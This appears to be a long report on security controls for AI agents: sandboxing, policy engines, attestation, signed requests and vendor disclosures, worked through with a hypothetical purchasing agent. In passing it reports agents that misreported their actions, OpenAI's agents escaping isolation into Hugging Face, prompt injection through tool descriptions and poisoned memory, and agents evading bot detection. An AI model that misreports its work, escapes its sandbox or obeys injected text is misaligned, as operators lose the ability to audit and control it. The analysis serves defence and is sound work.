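The payment system should enforce the $10,000 limit, and OpenShell should prevent the agent from accessing the money any other way. Even if the company gave the payment system one address for invoices up to $10,000 and another for larger ones, and let the agent reach only the first, the payment system would still have to reject larger invoices sent to that address.

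NVIDIA's newer description, *OpenShell*, adds inspection of Model Context Protocol (MCP) traffic. The supervisor can allow a read and block a write through the same service. This helps when several tools share one address, but if a rule permits approvals, something else still has to check whether a particular approval is sensible.

### Defaults that warn instead of blocking

By default, OpenShell denies connections to unlisted addresses and won't run an agent with administrator rights. Some other defaults are weaker than a reader of the policy file might expect, at least in the June 2026 version of NVIDIA's guidance.

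The most important field is "enforcement". If the developers leave it out, the proxy uses "audit" mode, which records a forbidden request and then forwards it. The agent could delete a purchase order through a service it was only supposed to read, and the company would learn about it from the log. NVIDIA recommends starting in audit mode to find mistakes in the rules and then switching to "enforce", but a company may forget to switch. An example in NVIDIA's schema reference gives an agent read-only access to a public software library without setting the field. Under the June default, the proxy would forward the agent's attempts to publish software there.

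Without the "protocol" field, the proxy checks the address and the program but not the individual requests. Once the connection to the payment system is open, the agent can send anything over it.

The file restrictions are also best-effort by default. If the machine's kernel doesn't support Landlock, the sandbox starts without them and issues a serious warning. The policy above sets "hard_requirement" instead, which stops the launch if OpenShell can't apply every file rule. This will sometimes stop a harmless launch because a listed folder is missing, but the protection is worth the inconvenience for an agent that handles money.

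When the agent requests an address outside its policy, OpenShell blocks the connection and asks an operator. *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Salesforce has connected these requests to Slack, where users can approve or reject them. An approval applies to every later connection to that address until someone destroys the sandbox, so one hasty approval can give the agent a lasting route out of the sandbox. For an agent with five tools and a settled routine, the company should refuse such requests and add any address the agent really needs to the policy file.

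### What OpenShell's log adds

OpenShell records every decision to allow or deny a connection. One reason to keep such a record outside the agent is that some agents in the summer's breakouts misreported what they had done (NVIDIA, 2026). The purchasing agent could leave a payment out of its own report, but the payment request would still have to go through the proxy.

The log gives the company a second record to compare with the harness's. For the $8,400 approval, a record of the proxy's checks would include the program, destination, method and path, but not the amount, so an auditor would still need the payment system's log.

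According to *NVIDIA OpenShell*, an entry in Agent Security Index's directory of security tools, OpenShell 0.1.7, from November, writes its audit records only in version 1.8.0 of OCSF, a common format for security events. This OpenShell version also lets agents send OpenTelemetry traces to a company's own collector. If a company upgrades and its monitoring software can't read the new records, its alarms may stop working.

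### A ceiling for the supplier checker

The supplier checker should run in its own sandbox, under a policy that lets it read supplier files and search public registers. The policy prover can check whether this policy stays within the sub-agent's ceiling and, if it doesn't, identify a specific action that exceeds the ceiling.

Suppose a developer copies the purchasing agent's policy to the supplier checker and forgets to remove the payment rule. If the ceiling for supplier checkers excludes payments, the prover will flag the POST to "/approvals". But if the company has set the ceiling at everything the purchasing agent may do, the policy will pass. The supplier checker will have no more authority than its parent, which satisfies the rule of attenuation, but it will still be able to approve invoices.

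The company also has to make sure that the sub-agent gets its own sandbox. A harness can start a sub-agent by running a second loop in the same process. OpenShell's restrictions would still apply to that loop, so the sub-agent couldn't exceed the parent's permissions. However, both agents' requests would reach the proxy from the same program and sandbox, so the proxy couldn't give the sub-agent narrower permissions. VentureBeat recommends that buyers ask vendors of agent security products about privilege inheritance. In OpenShell, this depends on how the harness starts its sub-agents.

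### Stopping the agent, in software and in hardware

The company can use the gateway to destroy the purchasing agent's sandbox, or to remove the payment rule while the agent runs, so that the agent can still read invoices but can't approve them. According to Agent Security Index, version 0.1.6 added the ability to suspend and resume a sandbox.

NVIDIA hardware can provide another way to stop an agent. The company's Open Agent Safety Platform, launched on 28 September, includes OpenShell and an optional component called Sentry. Sentry runs on a data processing unit, a separate processor that handles a server's network traffic. Mascellino reports NVIDIA's claim that Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds. In one of NVIDIA's server designs, the data processing unit is on the machine's only path to the model, so it can cut the agent off from the model as well as from its tools.

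Separate hardware may keep working after an attacker takes over the main machine. OpenShell's file and process restrictions depend on the machine's kernel, so an agent that gained control of the kernel could disable them. Sentry would still have to detect the problem. It can react quickly to traffic that breaks a rule, but an improper $8,400 payment looks much like a proper one. A response in milliseconds also doesn't shorten the ten minutes or more that people may need to notice a fraud. The manufacturer should fix its payment rules before considering buying special hardware.

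### Microsoft's toolkit runs inside the agent

Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* describes an open-source set of seven packages, released in April 2026, that puts most of the controls closer to the agent. Its policy engine, Agent OS, intercepts each action before the agent carries it out. It accepts rules in Cedar, Rego or YAML, so the company could reuse its existing $10,000 rule with few changes.

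Another package, Agent Mesh, gives each agent a key pair and a decentralized identifier, which is a name the agent can prove it controls without relying on a central issuer. It also gives each agent a trust score from 0 to 1,000, divided into five tiers. The Agent Runtime package sorts agents into "execution rings" with different privileges, an idea borrowed from computer processors, and includes a kill switch. It can also coordinate multi-step transactions, which would help if someone stopped the purchasing agent halfway through changing a supplier's details in two systems.

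Microsoft describes adjusting an agent's privileges as its trust score changes, while NVIDIA would let risk signals reduce an agent's authority but never increase it. NVIDIA's rule is safer for payments because an attacker could otherwise have a hijacked agent approve hundreds of honest invoices to raise its score and gain privileges. The head of purchasing can still use the score to decide which agents to review first.

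Microsoft's toolkit connects to an agent through hooks that agent frameworks already provide, so developers can add it without rewriting the agent. In LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, the toolkit uses callbacks, which are functions the framework runs at certain moments, such as just before a tool call.

A check at this point can read the tool's name and arguments, including the $8,400 amount, before the harness turns them into a web request. OpenShell's rule for the payment system can't read that amount directly. The check is also fast. Microsoft reports that 99% of policy decisions take less than 0.1 milliseconds, though the announcement doesn't say what hardware or rules it used. The figure is plausible, since Tallam's policy engine needed only microseconds for a similar job. Microsoft's figure presumably excludes the time to look up a supplier's file or wait for a person,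 which would matter more.

A callback, like a gateway between the harness and its tools, misses anything that doesn't go through it, such as a request sent by a script. Other code in the same process may also be able to change the callback or read the agent's credentials from memory. A processor stops ordinary programs from writing to an operating system kernel's memory, but nothing similar protects a callback from the rest of its own process, so Microsoft overstates the protection when it compares its policy engine to a kernel. The execution rings have the same limitation unless something outside the process enforces them.

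NVIDIA makes this the main argument for OpenShell, and considers the critical failure to be an agent with full access that polices itself. Microsoft would answer that its toolkit is one of several layers, since its announcement says that no security layer is a silver bullet. The two products can also work together. The toolkit could reject an $84,000 approval early and explain why, while OpenShell blocked other routes to the payment system. The payment system would check the amount again in case the toolkit had failed.

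Microsoft calls its toolkit's enforcement deterministic. That description fits written rules, but the toolkit also uses a classifier to detect when someone has hijacked an agent's goal and a majority vote across models to deal with false memories, and both can make mistakes. Microsoft also says that the toolkit addresses all ten risks on a list for agents from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. This means that Microsoft has matched a feature to each risk, which doesn't show how often the features work.

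The policy engine is also stateless, meaning it keeps nothing from one decision to the next. This makes it easy to run many copies at once, but the engine can't count three $8,000 invoices together unless another system gives it the running total.

### Hosted platforms

Many companies will run their agents on a cloud provider's platform instead of installing a runtime. The provider then sets up some of the controls, and the customer has to find out which ones.

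When Amazon released Bedrock AgentCore in 2025, the service by default ran each user's session in its own small virtual machine and created an identity for each agent it hosted. In December 2025, Amazon announced a feature that checks tool calls against Cedar rules. Customers had to write the rules and route their tools through Amazon's gateway, so the feature would not check calls that the agent made directly to a tool.

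Google's Agent Engine had a weaker identity default in 2025. Unless customers chose otherwise, their agents ran under an account that other agents in the same project could share. Customers could give each agent its own identity, but they had to know the option existed. For the manufacturer, the default would have recreated the shared-login problem within Google's cloud.

Microsoft's Agent 365 is more of a management system than a runtime. Microsoft's *Implement governance across the agent lifecycle* describes how a customer's IT department approves each new agent and applies a policy template to it. Administrators choose which data, tools and other agents it can use. They can also write rules that flag agents without an owner, block risky ones and retire those that nobody uses. The audit log shows who approved an agent, what it accessed and how it behaved. This comes closest to how a company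 would experience controls at origination, because an agent gets an owner, a policy and an end date through one process. It works only for agents that go through that process, and administrators still have to choose sensible templates.

A provider's power to stop an agent depends on what the provider runs. Amazon and Google can halt an agent on their own machines, and their customers can end a session or delete the agent. Agent 365 is meant to cover agents wherever a company builds them. If an administrator blocks an agent that runs on somebody else's servers, the agent should lose access to the company's Microsoft services, but its process may keep running and using any other credentials it has. None of the three providers can recall a payment that the manufacturer's bank has already sent.

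### Sandboxes for coding agents

Coding agents need broad access to files and commands, so their makers have built sandboxes into them. Claude Code gained one in October 2025. Users who turn it on can limit which folders its commands may change and which websites they may contact. OpenAI's Codex ran commands in a sandbox by default in 2025. The commands could write at most to the project folder and had no network access unless the user allowed it.

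NVIDIA argues that the protections in tools such as Claude Code are inside the agent. This is true of their instructions and permission prompts, but not entirely of their sandboxes, because the operating system enforces the limits. Claude Code's sandbox still leaves a gap because it covers the commands Claude Code runs but not the harness, which can edit files with its own tools. OpenShell can run Claude Code or Codex unmodified inside a sandbox that contains the whole harness.

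The built-in sandbox is probably enough for one developer working on a test project. But it gives the agent no identity separate from the developer's, and the developer can turn it off. A company that lets coding agents change production systems needs controls that the developer doesn't manage.

### Trend Micro's criticism

In early 2026, the security company Trend Micro reviewed OpenShell as part of NemoClaw, NVIDIA's package for running the agent OpenClaw. It praised OpenShell for isolating agents at the kernel level and putting checks outside the agent's process. It mainly objected that OpenShell controlled what each agent did on its machine but not what agents told each other. If a policy let an agent contact a billing service, OpenShell would pass along any message, even one prompted by a hostile tool description.

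NVIDIA's newer description partly addresses this with MCP inspection, which can block a forbidden kind of request even when the destination is on the approved list. The inspection can't detect deception in a permitted request. If a hostile web page corrupts the supplier checker's report, the report still reaches the purchasing agent, because the policy has to allow that channel. Checking the bank account against the supplier's file remains a better defence than inspecting the message.

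Trend Micro supports its case with BlueRock Security's scan of more than 9,000 MCP servers. The scan found that 43% had flaws that could let an attacker run commands, and that 36.7% could be open to attacks that make a server send requests on the attacker's behalf. These figures are a good reason to distrust MCP servers, but they don't measure how well OpenShell works. OpenShell can stop the purchasing agent from contacting an unapproved server, but it can't fix these flaws in an approved server that runs elsewhere.

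An attacker who gets a false note into an agent's saved files today can influence a payment next month, when the original attack may no longer be in the logs. Trend Micro says that NemoClaw has no defence against this. A company could recreate the sandbox every morning without the old notes, but the agent would then forget useful information too. It would be better to keep the purchasing agent's facts about suppliers in a database that it can read but not change.

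The review also found no cryptographic proof that the model running in the sandbox was the one the company had approved. If someone replaced the model, the sandbox would confine the replacement too, but the company might not know its agent had changed.

Trend Micro recommends adding another layer of software to inspect what agents are doing, a market it has reason to promote. Its technical points are still sound, and it treats most of them as limits of what a sandbox is meant to do rather than defects in NVIDIA's work.

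### What anyone has measured

There is little independent evidence of how well these products resist attacks. In November, Agent Security Index had no lab results for any tool in its directory, including OpenShell. Microsoft says its toolkit has more than 9,500 tests. Such tests can show that the code works as its developers intended, but an attacker will look for cases they didn't expect.

NVIDIA's page about its reference architecture reports measurements by CoreWeave, a cloud company. On NVIDIA's Vera processors, sandboxes started more than three times as fast as on a leading competing chip, and agents completed their loops 1.8 times as fast. The speed may interest a company that runs thousands of agents, but these measurements don't test whether an agent can escape its sandbox.

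CBS News' *Nvidia says its new OpenShell platform can stop AI agents* reports NVIDIA's claim that the platform could have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face. It might have, because refusing unlisted connections is the right kind of control against agents that look for a way out, and a record outside the sandbox could have revealed their attempts sooner. But OpenAI also believed it had isolated its agents, and they found a path it hadn't anticipated. To support its claim, NVIDIA would have to give similar agents the same opportunity inside OpenShell and report what happened.

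NVIDIA says that more than 100 organisations, including Anthropic and Microsoft, are working with its platform, but this is weak evidence of adoption because "working with" could mean anything from a trial to daily use. LeMagIT's *Avec OpenShell, Nvidia applique la logique « zero trust » aux agents IA* (2026) welcomes the familiar components in NVIDIA's reference architecture, but says that the architecture's cost and the effort of managing it currently look high.

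The company can test the most important properties itself before it trusts a product with payments. A developer working inside the sandbox can try to reach an unlisted website, delete a purchase order through a read-only connection, and print the payment token. The developer can then start a sub-agent and have it attempt an approval, and finally stop the agent mid-task to see which processes keep running. These tests would take an afternoon and would catch mistakes such as leaving the proxy in audit mode, but they wouldn't show what a capable attacker could do with a month to prepare.

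The table compares the controls each system offers. The entries for Amazon, Google and the coding agents describe the products as they were in late 2025.

| System | Identity | Policy | Record | Means of stopping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenShell | Distinguishes sandboxes and programs; other services see only the token it supplies | Checks files, processes and network requests outside the agent | Logs decisions to allow or deny | Suspend or destroy the sandbox; Sentry hardware is optional |
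| Agent Governance Toolkit | A key pair and identifier for each agent | Checks tool calls through hooks in the agent's framework | Collects evidence for compliance | Kill switch |
| Microsoft Agent 365 | An entry for each agent that IT approves | Templates and access limits that administrators choose | Approvals, access and behaviour | Block an agent or let it expire |
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | Created for each hosted agent | Cedar rules, if the customer writes them and uses the gateway | Activity data in Amazon's monitoring service | End the session |
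| Google Agent Engine | A shared account, unless the customer chooses separate identities | Access permissions that the customer sets | Logs, with detailed traces if the customer turns them on | Delete the hosted agent |
| Claude Code and Codex sandboxes | Usually the developer's own | File and network limits on commands | Session history on the developer's computer | The developer interrupts or closes the program |

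## Whether the controls survive copying and modification

A developer can switch off the sandbox in Claude Code because it runs on the developer's own computer. Similarly, whoever runs the machine or service that hosts any other control can remove that control. The purchasing agent's controls are in five places. One is the relying party, meaning a service, business or person that deals with an agent and has to decide whether to trust it. For the purchasing agent, this is mainly the payment system.

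| Where the control resides | Example | Who can remove it | If someone copies the agent elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | A tendency to stop and ask when instructions are unclear | Anyone who can train the weights further | It goes with the weights |
| Harness | The rule that sends larger invoices to the head of purchasing | Anyone who can edit the code | It goes with the code |
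| Runtime | Network limits, a connection log, a stop switch | The machine's administrator | It stays behind |
| Credential service | Short-lived certificates and tokens | The company that runs the service | It stays behind |
| Relying party | Refusal of approvals above $10,000 | The payment system's owner | It still applies to the copy's requests |

The controls that travel with a copy are therefore the ones its new owner can edit.

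Suppose an employee leaves the company and takes the purchasing agent's files home. The copy will run, and its harness will still contain the $10,000 rule unless the former employee deletes it. But SPIRE issues certificates only to processes on machines the company has registered, so the copy can't get one, and the payment system refuses its requests. A token copied with the files might work until it expired. The company can block the copy from the company's accounts but can't shut it down, because the stop switch is in the runtime, which the employee didn't take. The files also describe how the company handles invoices, which would help someone write convincing emails to its suppliers.

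### Three ways to run an agent

Some agents run entirely on their supplier's servers. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that Cloudflare, which provides hosting and security for websites, gives Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots as examples. The user gives instructions, and the agent works through a browser or computer in the cloud. The user can't edit the weights, harness or runtime, and the supplier can halt every copy at once. But the supplier can also loosen a control or change the model overnight, and a business that depends on the agent may have only the supplier's word that the earlier safeguards are still in place.

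In the second arrangement, the user runs an open-source harness such as OpenClaw and connects it to a hosted model. The user can delete the harness's confirmation prompts, log or spending check, but can't remove the caution trained into the model, because the weights stay on the provider's servers. The provider can also monitor the text sent to and from the model and suspend the account. This restrains the user, but a user who loses one account can connect the same harness to another provider's model.

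In the third arrangement, the owner runs open weights, which a developer has published for anyone to download, on its own hardware. The owner controls everything up to the relying party. Further training can weaken the model's caution, and the developer can't recall copies that people already have. The agent may still be well controlled. The manufacturer might choose this arrangement to keep suppliers' prices confidential and could install all the same controls, but each would depend on the owner wanting it.

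| Control | Supplier's servers | Open-source harness, hosted model | Open weights, private hardware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained caution | Supplier | Model's provider | Owner |
| Harness checks | Supplier | User | Owner |
| Sandbox, log and stop switch | Supplier | User | Owner |
| Power to cut off the model | Supplier | Model's provider | Owner |
| Access to a bank, shop or payment system | Relying party | Relying party | Relying party |

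Attackers are using the second and third arrangements. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI agents. It explained that attackers combine hacking frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). When an attacker runs an open model, no provider can suspend the account. A reseller hides the attacker from the provider, so if the provider closes the reseller's account, the attacker can buy access from someone else.

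More encouragingly, the NCSC also found that the agents exploited no new kinds of weakness, that they were noisy enough to detect easily, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The target applies these practices, such as removing a forgotten key or protecting an exposed interface, to its own systems, so they work whichever model the attacker uses.

### Proving which software is running

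A relying party usually can't inspect the computer an agent runs on, but it can ask for evidence. Remote attestation lets one machine prove to another what software it has loaded.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) proposes binding an agent's identity to its exact code and model. The coalition is an industry group, and the paper's contributors include employees of Google, IBM and Intel. The paper lists among its threats an attacker who replaces the approved model while the agent keeps its credentials. Trend Micro found no proof against such a swap when it reviewed NVIDIA's OpenShell.

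The proposal starts with a manifest, a signed file that gives the hash and version of the agent's code, identifies the model and names whoever approved them. The company then needs a processor with a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose memory the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. For a purchasing agent that uses open weights on the manufacturer's own server, attestation could work like this:

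1. As the protected area starts, it hashes each component it loads, such as the operating system, the harness, the agent's instructions and the model weights. It combines them into one value, the measurement.
2. The protected area creates a key pair and keeps the private key inside.
3. The company's attestation service sends a random number. The processor signs the measurement, the public key and the random number together, using a key that traces back to the chip's maker. The signed result is called a quote.
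4. The attestation service checks the signature, confirms that the random number is the one it just sent, and compares the measurement with the value it expects for the approved manifest.
5. If everything matches, the service issues a short-lived certificate for the agent's public key. The payment system checks this certificate before it accepts an approval.

The protected area can combine the hashes as an audit log's hash chain does, so changing a single weight or one line of the harness changes the final value. The random number stops an attacker from reusing an old quote, and the key pair ties the certificate to this one protected area. The former employee's copy would fail because it has neither a valid quote from the company's server nor the private key.

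Under the coalition's proposal, an agent that fails the check loses access to high-impact actions, and the failure triggers revocation. The coalition asks for this only for agents whose tasks demand higher assurance. An agent that answers public questions could use an ordinary short-lived credential, but the purchasing agent belongs in the strictest group because it handles money.

### What a valid measurement leaves unproved

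A valid measurement proves that the approved software loaded, but it doesn't prove that the software is behaving well. If the approved harness has a bug, every copy with a valid measurement has the same bug. The purchasing agent also reads its invoices after the measurement, so hostile text in them can mislead it without changing any hash. Slides from the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) similarly state that attestation establishes the integrity of the code and runtime but doesn't replace authorisation, policy checks or logs.

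The relying party also needs to check who signed the manifest. An attacker can alter an agent, write a manifest for the altered version and sign it. The quote will then match the manifest, and the relying party can reject the agent only by checking the signer against its list of accepted signers.

When an open-source harness calls a hosted model, measuring the user's machine can't cover the weights on the provider's servers. The provider would have to attest to its own machines and connect that evidence to each response. Otherwise, the payment system can verify that the right harness is running, but not which model it calls. Even on private hardware, if the model runs on a separate graphics processor, that processor must also be inside the protected boundary.

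The scheme also depends on the chip's maker and on the secrecy of the keys inside the chip. This is a bigger concern with private hardware than in a data centre, because the person with a motive to cheat may have physical access to the machine.

Updates would probably cause the most trouble in practice. Every new version of the harness, the instructions or the model needs a new manifest, and an agent that installs its own plugins will soon differ from any approved version. Practitioners may not have reached this problem yet. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) reported that the audience at a spring 2026 conference session asked repeatedly about identity and not about hardware attestation. This is weak evidence because it comes from one audience, but companies do need basic identity first, since measuring an agent is of little use if it shares a login with other agents.

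### How a website can recognise an agent

Attestation has an effect only when a relying party refuses agents that lack the evidence. It doesn't prevent anyone from running an altered agent. The manufacturer's payment system can easily refuse agents without evidence because it can require every agent to be in the company's register. A shop on the open web deals with agents it doesn't know, and the Coalition for Secure AI describes two ways for it to decide which to accept. It can consult a registry of agents that somebody has checked in advance, or verify signed, time-limited claims that come with each request.

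Web Bot Auth is a draft standard for signed web requests. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the September 2026 version, in which an agent's operator publishes its public keys at a web address. The agent signs each request with the matching private key and includes that address. A shop that receives the request fetches the keys, checks the signature, and can then recognise, slow down or block all requests signed under that address. The shop and the operator need no earlier relationship.

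A valid signature proves only that the request came from someone who holds a key published at that address. The shop doesn't know who operates the agent, whether it is harmless or whether the customer authorised the purchase. An operator can also abandon a blocked address and set up another. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for honest clients that want sites to recognise them.

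The minimum signature covers the shop's domain but not the page or the contents of the request. Anyone who captured it could attach it to a different request to the same shop until it expired, which matters more for a purchase than for reading a page. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of at most 24 hours, while Cloudflare suggests about a minute, according to Rijo's *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (2026). An agent that places orders should also sign a hash of the request's contents, which the draft leaves optional. The draft provides no way to revoke a key, so a stolen key keeps working at each site until the site refreshes its stored copy of the operator's keys.

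A signature from Muse also covers all of Muse's users, so a shop that blocks the agent because one user committed fraud turns away all the others. Rijo describes a Cloudflare feature called a Hashed User ID, which lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent. Cloudflare has announced a coalition to take related work to standards bodies, but has not named its members.

### Payment networks as gatekeepers

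Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay, both built in October 2025, use the same kind of signature. Shops already rely on card networks to verify payments, so they could learn about the agent through the same channel. The Coalition for Secure AI classes Visa's protocol as a registry and considers registries suited to closed systems with strong checks on entry.

Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production in October and expected that number to double in the coming months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026). In November, more than 50 payment companies and other partners joined an Asia-Pacific programme that tests, among other things, how to identify trusted agents, according to FinWave Japan's *Visa、「Agentic Ready」第2段階を開始、AIエージェント決済の受け入れ整備を拡大* (2026). But agents' transactions remained limited, according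 to Hobart-Williams's *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (2026). The schemes have therefore had little exposure to determined fraud.

Signed requests are further along, but coverage is uneven. OpenAI signs requests from its ChatGPT agent, and Amazon's AgentCore signs its browser traffic. Google signs only some requests, calls its implementation experimental and advises sites to keep checking IP addresses first. Meta began signing around 12 October, without an announcement. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) cites a researcher at the security company DataDome who still saw relatively few signed requests from Meta at the end of October.

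Meta's slow start matters because Muse sends so many requests. *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees* (Southern, 2026) reports that Muse accounted for most of the agent requests that another security firm observed in one month. Most agent requests in that firm's data went to product and search pages, not checkouts. A shop that had refused every unsigned agent this autumn would probably have turned away many shoppers.

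### Agents that look like people

A shop can refuse unidentified agents only if it knows they are agents. Loosemore (2026) warns public services and businesses in *Know Your Agent* that some agents work inside the customer's own browser or app, where the service may see only an ordinary logged-in customer.

Technical detection can narrow this gap. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) ran six web agents against test sites with various defences, including puzzles meant to stop bots. Some agents got past every defence, but the researchers could still tell all six from human visitors, and from one another, by combining details of the network connection, the request and the browser. Attempts to hide often made an agent easier to detect.

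These results are less reassuring for a real shop, whose customers use thousands of combinations of devices, browsers and accessibility software. The researchers used their own machines as the baseline for human visitors, so a rule that works on six known agents could wrongly block some of those customers. Makers of agents can also adapt once they learn what identifies their agents.

Companies face a similar problem with their own staff. In the April 2026 survey, 82% of enterprises had unknown agents, but that figure doesn't measure how many each company had or what those agents could reach. An unknown agent that an employee has connected to the invoice mailbox and the payment system is a much more serious oversight than one that summarises public news.

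The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that companies first find and register their agents and end shared accounts, then automate the search to catch new agents. A company can look for payments to model providers, network traffic to their services, and permissions that employees have granted to outside applications. An agent that runs on an open-weights model on an employee's laptop generates no such payments or traffic. The company may find that agent only when it tries to access a system, which is another reason to require a registered identity at the payment system.

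### Whether to refuse unidentified agents

The best argument for requiring identification is that honest agents are already harmed without it, because websites' defences associate automation with abuse. They are "guilty by association", a phrase from slides on Google's reCAPTCHA at an IETF meeting. A signature gives a well-behaved agent a way through and gives the site someone to complain to. Blocking all automation is no longer practical for many sites. Fortune (2026) reported that, by Cloudflare's count, bots made 57.5% of webpage requests in June 2026, although that includes search crawlers and many other programs besides AI agents. Refusal by the relying party is also the only control that still works when the agent's owner has changed everything else.

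The burden of signing requests falls most heavily on people who run their own software. Anyone with a web address can in principle publish a key and sign requests, but each site has to decide which keys to trust, and many will use somebody else's list. Agent Community, a critic of Cloudflare's programme, objects that operators have to apply, meet Cloudflare's policy and reach a minimum volume of traffic, and that Cloudflare delists inactive operators. One person's home assistant might never qualify. Fayolle and colleagues cite an estimate that 22.7% of websites used Cloudflare in May, so a decision by Cloudflare can block a small competitor from a large part of the web. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest, because it sells the tools that check signatures.

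Attestation could make this worse. Editing an open-source harness changes its measurement, whether the edit fixes a security flaw or removes a safeguard. If shops accepted only measurements from a few large suppliers, people would lose much of the practical benefit of being able to modify their agents.

Anonymity is also difficult to preserve. Meunier and Major acknowledge that signing reduces it, and recommend keys that represent a company or a role instead of an individual. That protects the users of a large service, hidden among millions of others. But a person who runs an agent at home may be the only user behind its key, in which case the key can be used to track them. sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) summarises Cloudflare's view that a system for limiting traffic can have only two of three properties: decentralisation, anonymity and accountability.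 If so, a site that wants accountability has to give up either anonymity or openness to unknown operators.

Meunier and Major also caution that a missing signature is no evidence about the sender, since most web requests are unsigned. This is a good reason not to treat an unsigned request as an attack, but a bank doesn't need evidence of bad intent to ask for identification before it moves money.

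Whether a site should refuse an unidentified agent depends on what the agent is trying to do. Refusing to let it read a public catalogue would have all of these drawbacks and prevent little harm, because the site can limit how fast any visitor makes requests. The case for refusal is much stronger when an agent tries to place a large order or change bank details. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a similar compromise, in which unknown agents present short-lived credentials and get conservative permissions such as read-only access.

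For agents that pass as people, Loosemore recommends controls on the action itself, including a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the customer, a receipt and a way to undo the result. These work whether the request came from a person, a registered agent or an altered copy. One of the manufacturer's suppliers could let any agent browse its prices, require a verified business account for orders, and telephone a known contact before accepting new bank details. The supplier would still need to find its forgotten keys and exposed interfaces, because an attacker could use either to bypass the order page.

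## Who can supply the controls and who must

A supplier can protect its order page, but it can't lower the purchasing agent's spending limit or switch the agent off. The company that uses the agent can do both, and the companies that supply the agent's parts have some of the same powers. Governments can require these companies to use those powers, though few laws do so yet.

### What each party can see and stop

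Suppose the manufacturer rents a hosted model, runs an open-source harness on a cloud company's machines, and buys its login system from an identity provider. When the agent approves the $8,400 invoice, the model developer receives the text of the invoice and could refuse to process it, but never finds out whether the money moved. The cloud provider can see that a process contacted the payment system and can halt that process, but can't tell whether the manufacturer ordered the goods. The identity provider knows that the agent requested a token for the payment system. The harness developers know nothing about the payment, because the manufacturer runs its own copy of their code.

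| Party | Identity | Policy | Record | Means of stopping | Incentives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model developer | Knows the customer's account, but often not which agent is calling | Trained caution, and usage rules for every customer | Text sent to and from the model, if it keeps that text | Refuse requests or close the account | Wants to avoid scandal, but earns money from use |
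| Harness developer | Can give each agent and sub-agent a name | Default checks and confirmation prompts | Session logs on the user's machine | A stop command that the user controls | Wants users, who dislike interruptions |
| Runtime or cloud provider | Tells machines and sandboxes apart | Limits on files and network access | Processes and connections | Halt the process | Wants a reputation for security, but charges for running time |
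| Identity provider | Issues and checks credentials | Scopes and expiry times | Tokens issued and revoked | Cut off access, but not the process | Gains when companies register more agents |
| Deployer | Registers the agent and its owner | Business rules, such as the $10,000 limit | The fullest log, including the purpose of each action | Stop the agent in all its own systems | Bears many of the losses, but saves money when nobody has to supervise |
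| Government | Can require registration or disclosure | Can set minimum rules | Can demand records after an incident | Can order a company to stop | Answers to the public, but may also be a customer |

The deployer has the most complete set of powers and is the only party that knows what a payment is for, but its incentives are imperfect. The manufacturer introduced the agent to save staff time, and every review uses some of that time. If the agent leaks a supplier's bank details, the supplier suffers first, and the manufacturer may not be affected unless the supplier complains or sues.

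### What the makers of 30 agents disclose

Buyers have to rely mostly on what an agent's maker publishes to learn which controls come with it. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected that information for 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. They started with 95 candidates and kept general-purpose products that could do most of a task independently and that customers could use without engineering skills. Each product also had to attract substantial public interest or come from a major company. The list has 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for automating business tasks.

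For each agent, the researchers filled in 45 fields from public documents, websites and demonstrations, and a second researcher reviewed every entry. They gave the companies four weeks to correct mistakes, but only four of the 30 offered substantive comments. They did not test how the agents behaved. An empty field therefore means they found no public information, and the agent may still have a control that its maker never described.

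| Subject | What the Index found among 30 agents |
| --- | --- |
| Identification | 7 publish stable details that websites can use to verify them; 6 present themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers; 1 signs its requests |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | 21 have no documented default |
| Sandboxing | 9 document a sandbox or virtual machine |
| Monitoring | 10 show detailed traces of their actions, and 6 show summaries of their reasoning; 12 offer no usage monitoring beyond, at most, a notice when users reach a limit |
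| Stopping | 20 document a way to pause or stop; 4 run autonomously with no documented way |
| Safety testing | 25 disclose no internal results; 23 have no information on outside testing |

ChatGPT's agent was the only one in the Index that signed its requests, but several other large companies have since begun signing theirs, so this count has gone out of date fastest. Some makers have a commercial reason not to identify their agents. Browser Use advertised that its agent could get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human", and Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because its Comet browser didn't identify itself as an agent.

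The figure for stopping is better than the others, but a documented way to stop agents may be crude. On some business platforms, the customer can only stop all agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment.

Business platforms, which the manufacturer would be most likely to buy, disclose the least about safety. For these platforms, 66% of the fields on safety, evaluation and impact had no public information, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat applications. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight fields, while Manus and Moonshot AI's agent had it in one. Many business platforms instead publish security certificates, which may show that the vendor protects customers' data but give little indication of whether an agent will pay the wrong account.

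An agent's conduct depends on its tools, memory and permissions as well as its underlying model, so tests of the model alone don't fill this gap. Staufer and colleagues found safety documents about the agent itself for only four products, though the figure in one of their case studies is two.

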